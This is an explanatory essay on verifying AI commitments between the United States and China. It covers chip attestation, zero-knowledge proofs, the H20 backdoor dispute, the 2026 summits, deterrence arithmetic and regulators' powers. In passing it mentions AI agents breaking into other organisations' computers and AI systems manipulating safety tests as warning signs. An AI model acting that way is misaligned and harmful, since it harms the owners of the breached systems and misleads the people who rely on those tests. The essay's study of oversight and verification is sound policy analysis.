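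Model weights, however, are much harder to guard than warheads. A warhead is in one place, and once its owner has dismantled it, it is gone. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy the 800 gigabytes of a 400-billion-parameter model in about 11 minutes, leaving the original in place and every seal intact. Even if a developer deletes the weights in front of an inspector, the inspector can't tell from this whether other copies exist. To control the copies, inspectors would have to guard the computers from the start of training. Chips are more like plutonium, since nobody can copy them over a network.

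But inspectors can't check a chip by eye. The British and Norwegian barrier did one job with simple parts, while an H100 has billions of transistors, too small to see through an ordinary microscope. An inspector could take home a randomly chosen chip and still miss a hidden circuit. A radiation detector is separate from the object it measures, but in remote attestation the chip supplies the evidence about itself, so the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. Plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whatever its owner claims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can independently validate such physical measurements, whereas no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes from an AI system in advance.

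Software adds a difficulty because it changes often. Britain and Norway worked for eight years on a device that performs one fixed calculation, and still considered it unready. AI companies can change their training and serving programs every day, and they would not wait for two governments to approve each version. It would be more practical for the governments to jointly approve only a small measuring program that rarely changes and runs beside the company's own software. Inspectors would need evidence that the company couldn't bypass this program, so they would still face the problem of checking the chip.

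## Would states accept such verification for AI?

No government has yet agreed to let a rival check its AI work, with or without cryptography. China has alleged that an American chip contains the kind of tracking and shutdown features that some American lawmakers and researchers want to require. China and the United States now hold official talks on AI, but the reported results include no method for checking whether either side keeps its commitments.

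States are most likely to accept a narrow check that both sides designed and that runs on equipment neither controls alone. They are least likely to accept chips that a rival makes, tracks and can switch off.

### What each side would need

A state under inspection wants a check to reveal only what it agreed to reveal. A zero-knowledge proof can limit each check to a yes or no, but a series of answers can reveal much more. If the inspecting state can choose the threshold, it can ask whether a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations, then whether it used fewer than half as many, and so on. Each answer halves the possible range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. A treaty therefore has to fix the questions in advance. Compute accounting is harder to make acceptable because it starts from a list of all the state's known AI chips. A rival could use that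 list to work out how much computing power the state has, which may be one of the things the state most wants to hide.

An inspecting state wants evidence that the other side can't fake, but with remote attestation, that evidence can come from the inspected country's own industry. To believe a report from an American data centre, China would have to trust keys held by Nvidia, and it might fear that Washington could order Nvidia to sign false reports. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips.

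A country that buys its chips from a rival also has to worry that the check could become a way to shut them down. A treaty could forbid shutdowns, but whoever signs the chips' firmware updates could add a shutdown function later.

Finally, leaders have to rely on mathematics they can't judge themselves. A president can look at a satellite photograph of a missile silo, but needs scientists to check a 19-megabyte proof, and even those scientists might fear a flaw that only the other side knows about. That fear has some basis in history. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency had helped to develop. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. NIST advised against using it in 2013 and later withdrew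 it.

Proofs of the newer kind are easier to examine, because each state can write its own verifier from the published design and run it on its own computers. The two sides could also combine their standards. For example, a developer could commit to a model's weights with both SHA-256 and SM3, China's standard hash function. To swap the weights later, the developer would need a second file that matches both hashes, so the commitment stays binding as long as at least one of the functions is secure. But if either function leaked information about its input, the weights would no longer be secret.

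### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker variant of the H100, to stay within American limits on exports to China. The American government blocked its sale in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and to hand over supporting documents.

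The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. At least the first point was accurate, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Eight days before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had also recommended exploring location checks.

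Nvidia denied the accusation. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning and distinguished controls built into hardware from software that customers choose to run.

The *People's Daily*, the newspaper of China's Communist Party, asked Nvidia for "convincing security proofs". No tool in this field can supply them, so Nvidia could offer only its assurances and its reputation. A cryptographic proof can show that a chip did a calculation correctly, but not that the chip has no hidden circuit that does something else as well.

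An online account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV later called the H20 unsafe and wrote that a hardware backdoor could allow a remote shutdown. A few days after that, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The report gave Chinese officials another reason to be suspicious, even though the trackers were not part of the chips' design.

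The dispute is imperfect evidence of what China would accept. The regulator published no technical evidence against the H20, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards its own chips, so the summons may have been partly a bargaining move. But the dispute shows that China can cite tracking as a reason to reject a chip, even if the tracking has only been proposed in another country's parliament. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require some foreign cloud companies to run its Fleet Intelligence software will make it harder to reassure Beijing that such software is optional.

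American researchers continue to propose checks. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to verify where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. All of these methods could be ready in about a year. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors would do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald add that the same mechanisms could help monitor future international agreements.

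That overlap saves engineering work, but it could make an agreement harder to reach. Export controls are one-sided, since the United States checks chips abroad but nobody checks American data centres. A Chinese official who sees the same mechanism in a treaty might reasonably conclude that the treaty is a way to enforce export controls with China's permission.

### What the summits produced

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, but Washington issued no matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes this difference and says the talks could easily run into disputes over access, verification and relative advantage. As of September, the leaders had signed nothing on AI, and even the AI chips that the United States had licensed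 for China were not being shipped (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced more. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official list published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has one item on AI, in which the countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) summarises the White House's version, which also includes the incident channel and adds an agreement to use the term "super intelligence". Neither the list nor the summary mentions verification.

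A channel for reporting AI incidents doesn't require verification. If an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in another, the first government can use the channel to explain what happened, and the second can decide whether to believe it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposed US-China channel as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. Such a channel works between governments that distrust each other because neither has to give the other any access.

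Yuyuan Tantian, the same account that called the H20 unsafe, published *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) ("Picking the low-hanging fruit of Chinese-American cooperation on AI"). The piece quotes a person close to China's negotiators as saying that the two sides had too little time in September, so they mainly stated their positions and concerns and left specific problems to November.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

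US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result. After returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

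Human control over weapon strikes would be very hard to verify. A weapon system could require an officer's digital signature before each strike, and a proof could show that the signature was there, but not that the officer had read the target list or that the same military had no other system without this requirement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled mobile devices in areas such as weapons.

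War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, draws a related lesson from the 1963 nuclear test ban. The negotiators wanted to ban all tests, but the treaty left out underground ones, which would have required intrusive inspections. If AI talks go the same way, the first limits will cover what rivals can observe from outside, such as large data centres and their power supply.

### Chinese and Western researchers on verification

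The most direct attempt to find common ground appeared five days after the Shenzhen summit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was written by 12 Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues on AI safety. It covers lessons from past cooperation between the two countries, how to turn policy goals into concrete claims, and how to check those claims. Verification could let each country keep a safety commitment with more confidence that the other is keeping it too, which would widen the range of risks they could work on together.

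Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The methods in earlier sections fit this division fairly well. Inspectors and auditors provide oversight, systems such as FlashProve provide proofs, and network taps and chip security features are infrastructure. A combination meets the conditions for acceptance better than any single approach because each has a different weakness. Inspectors and auditors can be lied to, proofs cover only declared work, and infrastructure requires trust in its manufacturer.

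The mechanisms the paper proposes vary in maturity, and finding practical arrangements that both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of governments and companies. The paper therefore offers options and a plan for joint research, not a draft agreement, and neither government has endorsed it.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice, because Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without trusting each other first. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of a single answer or test score, but not yet of a frontier training run.

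Dong also explains that Beijing rejects safety tests built around American companies' closed models because it sees them as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington rejects safety pledges that no outsider can check because they offer little reassurance. Dong proposes continuous, independent verification that both sides design together, though deciding where to set red lines and where test data should come from would remain political questions.

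Dong is an academic, not a negotiator, but the two are fairly closely connected in China. Yuyuan Tantian describes how ideas from unofficial dialogues reach policymakers, and calls Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Dong's centre at Tsinghua, a central figure in those dialogues. Xiao told Yuyuan Tantian that an incident channel and measures against the misuse of AI are in China's interest, but the examples given of "low-hanging fruit" did not include verification.

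The two sides would also have to agree on what they are checking. Yuyuan Tantian points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and that American experts worry more about catastrophes while Chinese experts worry more about specific harms from everyday use. Diplomats can leave such a difference vague, but a proof system needs an exact statement to prove.

Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) mention a precedent for joint technical work between rivals, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, and the experiment helped later arms-control agreements. An AI version could be cheap and harmless. American and Chinese engineers could train a small open model together, with one team trying to hide extra training and the other trying to find it. Neither side would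 have to reveal secrets, because the weights, data and code would be public.

### A pact without trust

Some proposals accept that the US and China will go on distrusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the countries don't need shared values, only agreement on which catastrophes to avoid. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Under her proposal, the countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, an unusual jump in compute use, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. Both would slow down or pause certain kinds of development when the signs appeared.

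Wagman considers perfect verification impossible. She wants cheating to be likely enough to be discovered, and costly enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. How costly depends on the chance of discovery. If a state gains G by cheating successfully and loses L when it is caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × L > (1 − p) × G,

where p is the chance of being caught. With a gain of 100, the loss has to exceed these amounts:

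| Chance of being caught | Loss needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |

A careful cheater would exploit the weakest check, so the lowest figure matters most. Rivals can threaten each other with tariffs, export bans or an AI race, but it is hard to see what penalty would be nine times as large as the benefit of reaching superintelligence first. Wagman's argument therefore works best if verification is already fairly good, or if a state would gain little by cheating because the forbidden system would also endanger its owner.

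Penalties have also had less attention than detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, lists among its limitations that it does not specify what should happen after someone finds a violation. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Panda and McKeon (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Trust, but P(verify)*, based on experience with nuclear weapons, where the main obstacles to strong verification were political.

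### Second place

Even if every proof worked perfectly, a political obstacle would remain. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

A deal's terms determine whether it locks in the current ranking. Suppose one country's largest training run uses 10^27 operations and the other's uses 10^26. If both promise to grow by no more than 50% a year, the leader can stay ten times ahead throughout the deal. If both promise to stay below 10^27, the second country can catch up. A proof system could check either promise, so the choice between them is political. China would presumably prefer the ceiling because it could then catch up, and American politicians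 might refuse it for the same reason.

Allowing every country the same percentage of error also favors the one with the most chips. If inspectors accept 5% of chip time going unexplained, a country with a million chips can hide the work of 50,000, while a country with 100,000 chips can hide the work of only 5,000. A fixed allowance of chip-hours would be fairer, but the leading country would have to account for its chips' work much more precisely.

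The threat that Salib and Goldstein recommend could get China to negotiate, but it conflicts with the promise that verification can't become an off-switch. A government that the other side has just threatened to throttle is unlikely to install chips that need the other side's licence. The threat and the verification would have to be separate, with any threat relying on trade and the verification relying on equipment that can only observe.

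The comparison with nuclear arms control may not persuade Beijing either. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that its writer mentioned American-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it fits Salib and Goldstein's argument that China won't sign a deal it expects to lose from.

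Washington has the opposite fear. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes his answer as a reason to work on verification, since evidence could reduce this doubt.

### Which remedy answers which objection

| Remedy | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
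|---|---|---|
| Open hardware designs | The chip may contain a hidden tracker or off-switch | Whether the factory followed the design |
| Equipment built by both sides | The other side may have rigged the device | Tampering after installation |
| Neutral computing cluster | The check may expose weights and data, or the owner may fake the result | Work that nobody declared |
| Several roots of trust | One side could forge evidence or stop the chips alone | Leaks and deadlock |
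| Physical inspection | Leaders can't judge the mathematics | Exposure of secret sites |

OpenTitan, a project that Google helped start, already publishes the complete logic design of a security chip, so Chinese engineers could look for a hidden function as easily as American ones. Both sides would still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the design. Because a security chip doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, they could choose an older one with larger circuits, take some finished chips apart and compare photographs of them with the published design. An AI chip like the H20 is too complex for this and its design is a trade secret, so open designs would suit only the device that does the checking.

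Building that device together would give both sides a reason to trust it, as the Trilateral Initiative's engineers intended with their plutonium detector. But it would take years, and U.S. export controls could restrict what American engineers share with Chinese ones. Congress might have to exempt verification equipment before the work could start.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes combining simple, special-purpose hardware in each country's data centres with a shared data centre that both sides have verified and that can run privacy-preserving computations. The shared data centre could be small. Repeating a thousandth of a training run of 10^25 operations takes 10^22 operations, which 128 H100s could do in a little over two days. The same number of chips a tenth as fast would take 23 days, so the parties could avoid using the most advanced chips and arguing over who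 may own them. They would still have to agree on a country to host the shared data centre, and each would have to send it parts of its most valuable models.

With several roots of trust, a report would count only if chips or security modules from both countries had signed it. Neither an American nor a Chinese company could then forge evidence without a key from the other country. Requiring both signatures on licences would be dangerous, because it would give each country a veto over the other's data centres. The safest arrangement is to require both signatures on evidence but no signatures to keep a data centre running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to reduce the need for shared trust by recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

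Physical inspection is the fallback if the cryptography fails or a leader doesn't believe it. An inspector can count chips, check seals and look for cables that shouldn't be there, and can explain the findings to a president in plain language. A treaty could let a failed proof trigger a visit, which would keep visits rare without relying on the proof alone. But a state with military work in the same building may refuse the visit, and the other side would then have to judge whether it is protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

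Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, argues that verification technologies could let both countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. But none of the remedies changes which country is ahead, so the terms of the deal have to resolve Salib and Goldstein's objection.

The American government is under some pressure to start work on verification. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked it to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a less ambitious option, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country mainly works on safety at home. Neither country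 would have to accept the other's checks, but they would get little evidence about each other.

### Would a regulator accept a proof instead of access?

A domestic regulator is in a stronger position than a rival state because it can often order a company to allow inspections. Panda distinguishes checks inside a state, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of civilian nuclear programmes, from checks between states under an arms-control agreement. A company can't reject its own regulator as a foreign adversary, so the case for revealing only a yes-or-no answer is weaker.

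Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. Companies that refuse risk a fine. The law obliges officials to protect trade secrets, but it does not require the Commission to accept a cryptographic proof in place of documents or access.

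The European Commission might accept such verification for narrow questions. A proof that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations would be better evidence than the developer's own figure, and a proof that customers receive the model that passed a safety evaluation would also be useful. The Commission would have less secret material to guard and could check many companies with a small staff.

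A proof is a poor replacement for access when the regulator doesn't yet know what to ask. If an agent has broken into another company's computers, investigators need to read the agent's logs, question engineers and follow up on things they didn't expect. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't allow this, because it is designed to reveal nothing except whether a specific claim is true.

The Commission would also have to defend its decisions in court. A faulty chip may cause a proof to fail, so a failed proof alone would rarely justify a fine. Investigators would need access to find out whether the company had cheated or its hardware had made an error. A company could also present a valid proof of a narrow fact as evidence that it had complied with the whole law.

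The AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, only if they need it to assess the system and if tests and checks based on the company's data and documents have not been enough. This order could also work with cryptographic proofs. Authorities would include a proof in the first checks and demand access only if those checks were not enough. Companies would then have a reason to provide good proofs, because these would make an intrusive inspection less likely.

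A proof would add more for regulators with fewer powers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but gives the state no general right to inspect their models. Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. A state like California could ask for proofs of specific claims in the published frameworks without first gaining the power to enter a data centre.

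Domestic checks would not automatically satisfy a foreign government. If the United States inspected its own companies and reported that all of them had kept a limit, China would still need a reason to believe the inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* does not address how each country would verify the other's domestic enforcement. Proofs could help because a company can show the same proof to its own regulator and to a foreign one, and neither has to trust an inspector's account of a private visit.
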